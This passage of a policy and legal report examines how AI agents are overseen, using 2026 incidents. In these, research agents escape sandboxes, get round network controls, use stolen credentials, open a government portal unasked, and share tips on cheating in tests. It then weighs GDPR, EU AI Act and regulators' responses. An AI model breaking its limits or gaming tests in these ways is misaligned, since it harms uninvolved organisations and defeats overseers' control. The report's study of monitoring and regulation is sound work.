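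The harm was probably small compared with the other cases. Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see, since the messages were the user's own. A list of permitted readers would have allowed the same summaries. But the organisations had decided that an AI system should not process these emails at all, and for a law firm or a hospital that decision may matter as much as who reads the result.

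### The four cases compared

The detection delays in the table run from the first known violation to the point at which someone understood it.

| Case | Constraint | What monitoring recorded | Detection delay | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | The website offered the public only finished reports | Records of the agent's run, which OpenAI reviewed later | Up to 54 days | Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after OpenAI documented the incident |
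| Hugging Face | Sandboxes without direct internet access | A team's observations in May; alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | 55 days from the first internet access; 9 days from the first code run on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face on 20 July, the day OpenAI made the connection; the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic's tests | Intended isolation, missing because of a misconfiguration | Transcripts, which Anthropic reviewed later | About three months for the earliest incidents | Irregular and the affected organisations from 27 July, three days after Anthropic identified the incidents; the public on 30 July |
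| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Confidentiality labels and a policy, which the software failed to apply in two folders | Microsoft detected the fault on 21 January | Unclear, because the fault's exact starting date is not public | Customers through a service alert; press coverage on 18 February |

Two companies with exceptional technical resources took weeks or months to detect the research incidents. Both had kept records detailed enough to reconstruct what the agents did, but no person or program with the authority to stop a run was reading them at the time.

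Reviewing the data afterwards is possible but expensive at this scale. The week before its executives appeared at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Information Age also reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

Notification depended much more on the companies' choices than on technology. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which already knew about its breach, on the day it made the connection. That same summer, it waited at least four weeks to tell Services Australia, which did not know it had been breached.

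### What incident reports cannot show

A constraint was missing or failed in all four cases, but this cannot show that built-in constraints are unreliable. Constraints that work rarely lead to an incident report, so nobody knows how many agents were refused and gave up. A few blocked attempts are known only because the same agents succeeded elsewhere. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept the research agent out. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent on 9 July before it found a way around them, and Hugging Face's systems refused some of the requests that another agent made with stolen credentials.

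The delays above exclude every violation that nobody has found yet, so the true average delay for monitors is probably longer, perhaps much longer.

Companies also control most of the evidence. In September, Fortune (2026) reported another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had turned a wiki site into a message board for sharing tips on how to cheat in tests. In its statement, OpenAI did not say what it had known or when, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Casar complained that OpenAI had still not disclosed how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access. Outside investigators can reduce this reliance on companies' own accounts. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let staff share confidential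 information with it. Such reviews still depend on the company having kept the right records.

The findings are hard to apply to released products because the safeguards were reduced. OpenAI switched off several protections so that its tests would measure what the models could do. It later found that using the ordinary ChatGPT software and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, and neither claim comes from outside testers, but safeguards can be expected to make a large difference. The incidents should still be taken seriously, because the agents reached the data of real organisations that had no say in which safeguards were on.

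The published cases are also a small and unrepresentative sample. Axios reported on 26 September that tens of thousands of incidents were under review. Many may turn out to be trivial, such as an agent opening a public page it did not need. The few cases with full timelines were serious or embarrassing enough for a company or government to explain in public.

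## Legal analysis: what oversight bodies can require

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves when to report incidents involving their agents and how much to disclose. Organisations have less choice when an agent handles personal data. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand any information it needs for its work, order an organisation to change how it handles data "in a specified manner" by a deadline, and ban it from processing the data altogether. It could, for example, give a company a week to cut an agent off from a particular database. It can also fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the law's basic principles. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with similar powers.

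Legal analysis can establish what these powers are and where they stop. They cover only personal data, for instance, so an agent that leaks the terms of a merger probably doesn't break data protection law, though it may break other laws. Legal analysis can't establish whether organisations comply, but the surveys on agents' access suggest that many fall short of the principles below.

### When an agent finds a new source

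Suppose a company asks an agent to plan next month's staff rota from a calendar of approved leave. Halfway through, the agent finds a folder of sick notes, which the personnel department keeps to arrange sick pay. The notes would help the agent predict who might be absent, but nobody has told it whether to look for them.

Under purpose limitation, the company may use the notes only for sick pay or for something compatible with it. Unless the staff consent or a specific law permits the new use, the company has to weigh how closely the two purposes are linked, how it obtained the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect staff, and what safeguards exist. Several of these factors count against using the notes for rota planning. The notes contain health data, for which the law also requires a separate justification. The staff had little choice about handing them in, and some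 might lose shifts if the company used them this way.

Even if the company decides that the new use is lawful, it must tell the staff before that use begins, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD). An agent can open a folder and use its contents within seconds, so the company can meet this requirement only if something makes the agent wait until the staff have been told.

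Data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires. Even if rota planning were a compatible use, the agent would need at most the dates of an absence, never the diagnosis. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about one name. Both plans answer the question, but the second exposes nobody else's data. This is close to Zhou and Zhang's idea of applying least privilege to the choice of plan, except that here the law requires it.

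Data protection by design means building these principles into a system from the start. Article 25 of the GDPR requires appropriate measures both when an organisation chooses its tools and while it uses them. By default, the system should handle only the personal data that each purpose needs. This limit applies to how much data it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can access it. The company should therefore have decided, before the rota agent started work, which folders it could open. If the agent had been unable to open the sick notes, nobody would have needed to decide during the task whether it could use them.

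Restricting an agent's access to folders doesn't fully protect sensitive data, because the agent can also create such data by inference. For example, it might infer from a pattern of absences in the leave calendar that someone is having regular hospital treatment. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to assess whether an agent could make such inferences even when its purpose has nothing to do with health.

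### Who is responsible for the agent's choices

Most of these duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* describes controllers as the main decision makers. This might seem to leave a gap in responsibility when an agent decides how to do a task, since no employee chose to open the sick notes.

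Reed, Austria and colleagues close this gap in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) by treating the company's choice to use a system that works out its own steps as a decision about how to process data. The company therefore remains the controller and is liable for what the agent does. The ICO likewise rejects treating agents as legal entities that could take the blame. Its Richard Nevinson says "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted by Stan in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026).

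A new data source can also involve new parties. The AEPD works out their roles by asking what the relationship would be if a person did the same task.

- If an agent looks up a shop's opening hours without revealing who is asking, the website has no role under data protection law.
- If the agent sends personal data to a translation service, the service becomes a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf and needs a suitable contract.
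- If the agent collects an employee's bill from a car rental firm, the firm is a controller in its own right.

An agent that tries an unfamiliar translation service halfway through a task could put the company in breach simply because the company has no contract with that service. The agent might also accept a website's terms or consent to tracking on the user's behalf. The AEPD suggests keeping a list of approved services and using one-time tokens that hide the user's identity from outside services.

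Even when liability is clear, the controller may not know enough to prevent a breach. Reed and colleagues point out that only developers know how their models tend to fail, and only customers know how the models will be used. Contracts can help. UK financial firms that outsource services must already ensure that suppliers disclose developments that could affect the service and give the regulator access to data and premises. But a supplier may resist making promises about an agent whose behaviour it can't predict either.

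### The UK report and the Spanish guide

The ICO and the AEPD published their documents a month apart and apply much the same law. The ICO mostly identifies problems, while the AEPD explains in more detail how to solve them.

| Topic | ICO, January 2026 | AEPD, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad purposes | Warns against purposes broad enough to cover anything an agent might do; recommends a specific purpose for each stage | Using an agent is not a purpose in itself; any additional use needs its own legal basis |
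| Access | No access to data "just because it might be useful in the future" | A need-to-know policy for each use, with approved services and limits on tools |
| Memory | Warns that one error in memory can affect many later decisions | Separate memories for different uses, cases or users; strict deletion dates; an option to switch memory off |
| Logging | Organisations may need a separate system to read logs and intervene | Records of the sources and services an agent used, with as little personal data as possible |
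| Human intervention | People must be able to contest significant automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene | Approval before sensitive or irreversible actions, or when an agent goes outside its scope |

In its advice on memory, the AEPD distinguishes between switching off an agent's memory, which is a built-in constraint, and prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored, which is an instruction-level limit. Its advice on logs also addresses a problem that monitoring creates. A log detailed enough to show who used the sick notes may itself contain health data, and the staff may have a right to see it. The AEPD therefore recommends replacing names with pseudonyms, setting expiry dates, and keeping the content of prompts out of the logs of shared components such as the language model.

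The AEPD also borrows a minimum standard from computer security called the Rule of 2. Without supervision, an agent may do any two of the following, but not all three: read material from unchecked sources, access sensitive information, and act automatically. An agent that answers incoming email automatically and has unrestricted access to the user's files does all three, so the AEPD would not allow it. Unattended agents failed most of the Flowsh runs that mixed confidential and untrusted data, so an organisation that follows the rule should expect its agents to complete less work unattended.

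The AEPD requires human reviewers to have the authority to change the outcome, relevant training, independence, and enough information and time for each decision. It also wants regular audits of whether the supervision works. Anthropic's study with planted dangerous commands is a good model for such an audit. An organisation whose reviewers did as badly as the study's testers could hardly call its supervision effective.

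Neither document creates new legal duties. In *Next steps*, the ICO tells readers not to treat its report as guidance or as a statement of what it expects from organisations. The AEPD describes its guide as introductory and not exhaustive. An authority would have to base an order or a fine on the underlying law. Still, a company that ignored the AEPD's advice might struggle to persuade the agency that its safeguards were appropriate.

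In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users understand their responsibilities. It covers agents in general, not just their use of personal data, so its advice would also apply to the merger terms.

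The ICO has since moved closer to binding rules. In May, the ICO (2026) announced plans for a code of practice on AI and separate guidance on agents. On 8 October it opened a call for evidence. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes the call as a 37-page account of how the regulator currently reads the law on six themes, including security, accountability and purpose limitation. The ICO is asking for evidence on ways to keep sessions separate, logs that reveal tampering, and identities for agents, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). The call isn't binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

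### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10, the main data governance duty in the EU's AI Act, covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. It applies to providers, the organisations that develop these systems or put them on the market. Providers must manage this data, which includes documenting where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected.

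In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that this works for a fixed dataset but not for an agent that gathers data during use. The rota agent's provider can't document in advance the origin of a folder the agent will find next spring, or remove the names from it. There may not even be a single original purpose to judge later uses against. Article 17 supports their reading, because it requires providers to have procedures for data operations performed "before and for the purpose of" putting the system on the market.

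Other parts of the Act do apply during use. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 14, the people overseeing it must be able to override or stop it. Article 72 requires the provider to collect information on how the system performs after sale and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 10. The organisation using the system (the "deployer") must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk. Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend as absolute.

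With these duties in force, someone should eventually find out that the rota agent has been reading sick notes, but none of the duties clearly requires anyone to check the origin and purpose of a new source before the agent uses it. Article 26(4) comes closest. It requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control it. It is debatable whether a deployer controls data that an agent finds for itself, though the reasoning about controllers suggests that it does. Either way, relevance is the wrong test, because the agent would use the sick notes precisely because they are highly relevant to the rota.

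The argument about Article 10 therefore holds, but the gap is narrower than that article alone suggests. The Act provides for oversight of agents after deployment, but leaves the GDPR to govern the purposes for which newly found personal data may be used. Gardhouse and her co-authors acknowledge that the GDPR remains the main law on personal data, but doubt that its impact assessments, which organisations must carry out before high-risk processing, suit agents whose data use is hard to specify in advance.

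These high-risk duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply, but those developers seldom see which files a customer's agent opens. Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. A tool for deciding promotions is high-risk, while a general office assistant may not be, even if it ends up using the same personnel files. For now, an authority that objected to the agent's use of the sick notes would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

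### A duty to restrict the agent technically

Reed and colleagues argue that an organisation can't comply with the GDPR through reviews of its agents' past decisions alone. The controller is liable for the agent's choices but can't reliably predict them. The agent's own explanation of a choice may be plausible but false, so reviewers may not learn what went wrong or how to prevent it next time. Data protection by design requires safeguards in the system itself. Reed and colleagues conclude that controllers must use technical means to keep the agent within the limits they intended.

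They also cite cases against Snap and H&M to suggest that regulators have already endorsed this view. Neither case concerned an AI agent, so the argument rests mostly on the text of the GDPR. Article 25 is more flexible than their conclusion implies. It requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" and lets controllers take account of the risk, the cost and the "state of the art", meaning existing protective technology. An agent that books meeting rooms might need little more than a staff policy, but it is much harder to see how a policy alone could be appropriate for an agent with access to health records.

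Experiments help to show which measures are adequate. In the FlowSeal tests, enforced blocking prevented far more leaks than instructions did, so a company that relied on a prompt to protect medical files would have trouble defending that choice. But it could reasonably object to the strictest designs if they stop agents from completing many of their tasks, as FIDES did. The law doesn't prescribe full information-flow control, and narrow permissions might be enough for the rota agent, which needs access to one calendar.

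Because controllers must consider the state of the art, the standard can also rise without a change in the law. As label checks become cheaper and more common, controllers will find it harder to justify leaving them out.

If this reading is right, the GDPR can require a controller to build in constraints, and the data protection authority can order the controller to add them. Built-in constraints are therefore not an alternative to oversight, although Hatta lists the two as separate recommendations. The controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance, so it needs test results and logs to show that the constraints work. The authority depends on the constraints because it can't inspect every folder an agent opens. A breach of Article 25 alone can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, half the maximum for breaching the basic principles.

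The duty may also correct a bad incentive. Reed and colleagues warn that thorough monitoring produces evidence against the organisation that pays for it, so some firms may prefer not to know what their agents do. For example, a log of leaks that a monitor found too late could support a fine. But firms have a reason to keep a log of transfers that a constraint blocked, because it helps to show that they met their duty.

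### What would make governance dynamic

An oversight body that revises its rules as agents change, as Hatta recommends, would need current information, a trigger for revision, the authority to change the rules, and a limit on that authority.

The first is difficult because most of the information belongs to the companies. The GDPR requires a controller to report most personal data breaches to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. This rule would not have shortened the weeks that may have passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done in the Medicare portal. The ICO's call for evidence provides broader information, but it depends on what companies choose to submit. Reed and colleagues want overseers to have access to logs and test results while a system is running. They expect that only automated supervision could cope with the volume, which would give the oversight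 body many of the same problems with false alarms as a company's own monitor.

A trigger prevents a body from collecting information indefinitely without acting on it. It can be a date, such as the annual review in the model charter for governance councils, or an event. The GDPR requires controllers to review an impact assessment when the risk changes, and the AEPD considers that introducing an agent calls for a new round of risk management. For agents, more specific events would also make sense as triggers, such as a new tool, a new model version or the first attempt to open a new kind of record. The last of these could be identified from the log of refusals.

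Oversight bodies often have only limited power to change the rules. The AI Act requires the European Commission to review its list of high-risk uses every year, and Article 7 lets the Commission add uses without a new law. But each addition must fall within an area already on the list and pose at least as much risk as the existing uses, and the European Parliament or the Council can object. The Commission can't use this power to rewrite Article 10, so the EU would need to pass an amendment to fix the problem with that article.

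Rules that are open to revision can be weakened. The most important revision of the AI Act so far postponed its high-risk duties, which left agents with fewer binding rules in 2026 than originally scheduled. An oversight body with wide discretion would face similar pressure from the organisations it regulates. Useful limits on that discretion would include requiring the body to publish its reasons, consult the people whose data is at stake as well as companies, and let courts review its decisions.

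Even without such pressure, revision can be slow. The ICO published its first report on agents in January 2026. On 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), it still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. An authority can act faster in a single case because it can order a controller to change a system without waiting for a new code.

### Open-ended standards and uncertainty

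Open-ended standards need less revision. The requirement to use only necessary data has applied unchanged to filing cabinets, databases and now agents. Reed and colleagues contrast this with the AI Act's detailed procedures, which can impose unsuitable steps on some systems and miss risks that legislators didn't anticipate. A regulator can easily check that a company completed its paperwork, but the paperwork protects people only if the legislators chose the right procedures.

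The drawback is that firms may not know what the standard requires. Reed and colleagues report that organisations hesitate to build safeguards when they can't tell whether the regulator will accept them. The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data intensive technologies* lists minimisation, purpose limitation and the division of responsibilities among the rules organisations find hard to apply. The people the ICO consulted disagreed about what minimisation means for agents. Some wanted users to choose an agent's data sources in advance and add more as it proved reliable, while others wanted to give it wide access from the start so that it could learn and perform better.

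Guidance can reduce this uncertainty, but it also changes the standard. Regulators tend to be lenient with firms that followed their guidance, so a duty to achieve a result gradually becomes a duty to take the recommended steps. Reed and colleagues describe the outcome as closer to "due diligence" than to an absolute obligation. This change seems acceptable if the steps are good and the regulator keeps them up to date. If the steps go out of date, firms could follow them faithfully and still let their agents misuse data.

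Reed and colleagues propose that, for standards such as reasonable care, an AI system should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. This test is familiar to courts and easy to adjust later, although Reed and colleagues admit that it leaves some uncertainty. It is better suited to judging the quality of a single decision than to governing access to data. A personnel officer who opened one sick note by mistake would do limited harm, while an agent with the same error rate could make the same mistake in thousands of files before anyone noticed. A standard for autonomous data use would therefore also need to limit how many records an agent can open before someone checks its work.

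## The record of oversight bodies

Since 2023, data protection authorities have several times told AI companies to stop using personal data. The cases concern chatbots whose makers had decided what data to collect, not agents that chose it themselves. They still show how fast an authority can act and what happens when a company disputes the authority's powers. The fullest record for agents is Australia's response to the Medicare incident.

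### Orders against chatbot makers

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about the collection and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, and on 11 April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make to have the ban lifted.

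| Case | What the authority did | What the company did | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Ordered a stop on 30 March 2023 | Withdrew the service, then restored it on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a way to object to training and an age check | €15 million fine in December 2024; a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Asked for information on 28 January 2025 and ordered a stop on 30 January | Replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply | The authority opened an investigation |
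| DeepSeek, South Korea | Recommended suspending new downloads, which stopped on 15 February 2025 | Accepted, and cut off a disputed transfer of users' prompts on 10 April | Downloads resumed on 28 April |

The emergency order led to changes in ChatGPT within about four weeks, whereas the fine took 21 months and a court overturned it. The power to order a temporary stop therefore looks more useful than the power to fine when a system changes every few months, at least against a company that wants to keep its customers in the country.

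DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows how much depends on that last condition. It disputed Italy's authority over it but cooperated with South Korea's regulator. The regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to another Chinese company without the users' consent, and told it to have the transferred text deleted. This resembles the problem of an agent passing data to a hosted service. The regulator got the transfer stopped but had no easy way to check what had happened to the copies.

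The Italian order could not undo the earlier use of data either. OpenAI kept the models it had trained on the disputed material. Regulators can go further. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos, as well as photos it had kept after people closed their accounts.

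In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of the Italian ban by comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, and more people in Italy used tools to bypass blocks. In their later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers, less experienced programmers briefly produced more, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The harm to output was probably short-lived, but its size is unclear. Neither analysis measured whether the ban protected anyone's data.

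### The FTC's inquiry

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the 2026 incidents, as part of an inquiry that began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

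The agency is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not have to wait for a new AI law. If a company tells customers that its agents stay within certain limits and the agents do not, the statement may be deceptive. The power applies less clearly when an agent breaks into a stranger's server during an internal test, because that does not obviously deceive a consumer.

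As far as is publicly known, the inquiry has produced demands for evidence but no charges, settlement or order to change a system. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. The subpoenas may also matter before any case is brought, because they let the FTC demand records that Australia's government could only hope OpenAI would hand over.

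### Australia after the notification

After Services Australia found OpenAI's email, the news spread slowly through the rest of the government. The dates below come from Information Age, government publications, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 1 |
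| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and notify the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 5 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 9 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 12 |
| 24 September | The government publishes terms of reference for a rapid review | 14 |
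| 6 October | OpenAI and Anthropic appear before a parliamentary committee | 26 |
| 10 November | The government publishes the review's 18 recommendations and accepts them all | 61 |

The 12-day delay in asking OpenAI for details is the hardest to defend, because the company's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The nine-day delay in telling the Prime Minister's office probably did less damage to the portal itself, since security staff were already working on repairs by 14 September. But the agent had reached four Australian government systems, and a coordinator could not ask whether other agencies were affected without knowing about the incident.

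Information Age reports that government staff also worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concluded that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government's incident procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for a novel case like this one. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new in kind, so they did not consider its wider implications early. That diagnosis seems fair. An email about a vulnerability in a website with no personal records would look routine to a technical team. The incident was important because an AI agent had found and used the vulnerability without being asked to.

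About 92 days passed between the agent's access to the portal and the Prime Minister's office hearing of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognise the incident, then at least 29 days to decide what to say. The government was responsible for the remaining 9 days. A rule requiring companies to report within three days of recognising an incident would have cut the delay by at least 26 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time OpenAI took to recognise the incident.

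The review was not fully independent. According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the department worked with the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia, both of which had handled the notification. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quoted Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as saying the report made clear that Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world. The government had not yet released the full report, so readers could not compare his summary with the criticism of its procedures.

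In 2024 an outside auditor, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", Information Age reported. The agency agreed to 10 recommendations, according to ANAO. Two years later its staff were checking the mailbox for security warnings once a day. The audit covered major attacks and business continuity, so it may not have examined the mailbox. Still, the case is a caution against treating an accepted recommendation as a completed change.

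### The hearing and OpenAI's promises

OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to an Australian Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and the Senate later cancelled the hearing. Both appeared before a joint parliamentary committee on 6 October. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologised there. He said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to their technical counterparts, when they should have gone to government officials.

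Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now reports incidents immediately. He also described an "immediate intervention" system for cases where the company finds its agents capable of unauthorised actions. The Queenslander reported in *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) that OpenAI had already announced an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks. The company's task force is separate from the one the government set up.

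OpenAI gave the committee a public explanation and some commitments, but the commitments have no deadline and no penalty for breaking them. Its earlier conduct is also a reason to want proof that it will keep them. On 28 July, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare incident. On 26 August OpenAI published plans to improve how it escalates and responds to incidents, but it did not email Services Australia until 15 days later.

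Some changes at OpenAI began before Australia could have influenced them. The Hugging Face incident had prompted the company to pause reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. By 26 August smaller runs were resuming, but the largest planned run remained on hold. The incident had also prompted OpenAI to require monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The commitment to immediate reporting is easier to connect with Australian pressure.

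### Rules Australia plans to make

Australia has so far changed its plans more than its law. The reviewers recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this sets no rule or starting date. The nearest deadline is the end of 2026, when agencies in charge of national crisis plans are due to report how AI affects them.

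On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further and announced a new AI safety regulator with power to enforce significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists six duties that the government is considering for AI companies:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
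- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

The last of these is the closest in the Australian plans to Hatta's dynamic governance, since it would let the regulator tighten a standard without returning to parliament each time. How far the regulator could tighten standards this way depends on wording that has not been written yet.

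The reviewers also asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm that they did not take reasonable steps to stop. This would give companies a reason to build in constraints and test them, but it could also make them reluctant to report anything. The reviewers therefore suggested protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, much as Australia already limits how its agencies may use what firms tell them about cyber attacks. This partly addresses Reed and colleagues' worry that good monitoring produces evidence against the firm that pays for it. Too much protection, however, would prevent the regulator from acting on what companies disclose.

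OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. When journalists asked Albanese whether it would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that fines will not work against companies this wealthy and that the people in charge need to be criminally liable.

Staffing may matter as much as penalties. The plan assigns model testing to the AI Safety Institute, and the Australian Computer Society asked where the skilled staff would come from. Existing regulators are already stretched. White reports that complaints to the Australian privacy regulator rose 60% between 2024–25 and 2025–26 and are still rising. The regulator's commissioner, Carly Kind, thinks AI companies calling for regulation often overlook how much law already applies to them.

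The reviewers look partly to the companies for expertise. They recommend staff exchanges with AI developers, cooperation with OpenAI's task force, and encouraging developers to set up research and training in Australia. They expect this last step to increase the government's leverage. It might, because a company with offices and data centres in a country has more to lose there, but the company could also threaten to withdraw them.

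### Who could stop the runs at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident involved several bodies within and around OpenAI, and their powers differed a great deal.

| Body | Part in the incident | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
| On-call staff and incident responders | Let a run continue after the alert of 27 June; stopped active runs on 19 July | Power to stop |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversaw the company's review and received regular briefings on new controls | Oversight after the event, and power to halt the release of a model |
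| Safety Advisory Group | Was due to consider the findings once the review was complete | Advice |
| CrowdStrike, a security company | Checked OpenAI's account of what the agents did | Review after the event |
| METR and Redwood Research | Investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning | Review after the event |

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. Its best-known power is over releases, which could not have prevented the break-in because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it did the damage during testing. A committee that approves releases also needs either to approve risky internal tests before they begin or to have someone on duty with the authority to interrupt them.

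In a post, OpenAI described the committee as overseeing the review and hearing about the effects of stricter controls, which slowed research. OpenAI did not credit the committee with ordering the pause in training, either in that post or in its later account. The committee may have pressed for the pause in private, but outsiders cannot tell, so the public record supports little more than calling it an overseer of the response.

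Only the responders could have acted in time, and on 27 June they did not understand what they were seeing. OpenAI has since drawn up clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It eventually aims to have software shut down severe cases without waiting for anyone. That would be much faster than any committee, but false alarms would cut short some harmless runs.

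### The outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices, where they worked for a total of six days. Their 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's own. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces its opening. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

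The outside investigation was a real check on OpenAI because the investigators could form their own view of why the agents behaved as they did, and OpenAI could not quietly leave out a finding it disliked. But the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, after the early warnings that OpenAI's staff had misjudged. The outside evidence is therefore strongest on the agents' conduct, and the account of how OpenAI missed the warnings still comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

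The investigators also had no power to order anything and were there because OpenAI let them in. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that the incident probably falls below the legal reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, and that even an incident above them would require little more than a summary. A company that expected an embarrassing result could therefore have refused the investigators without breaking those laws.

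An investigation after an incident can still prevent later ones. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of one organisation's openness leading another to find violations, but it depended on Anthropic choosing to look, since no regulator had ordered the search.

### Regulatory sandboxes

An oversight body could also get involved before a product goes into general use. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product with a regulator's supervision and advice. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Firms that follow the authority's guidance in good faith are protected from administrative fines for what happens during the test. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced.

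A regulatory sandbox is attractive for AI agents because the regulator could watch which data a system looks for and revise the conditions before the system reaches thousands of users. However, the best evaluation of an existing sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, measures fundraising. It found that firms that entered the UK financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half.

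Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention, but the extra funding doesn't show whether customers were any safer. Entry is also voluntary, so the firms that apply are likely to be the more careful ones. A useful test for agents would follow products after they left the sandbox and compare their counts of excess data access and leaks with those of similar products that had never been in one.

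### Agents as overseers

Hatta suggests that AI systems might take part in governance. Language-model monitors already do some of this work. It is less clear whether agents can share responsibility for safety, and one recent set of experiments suggests that this depends on how people divide it.

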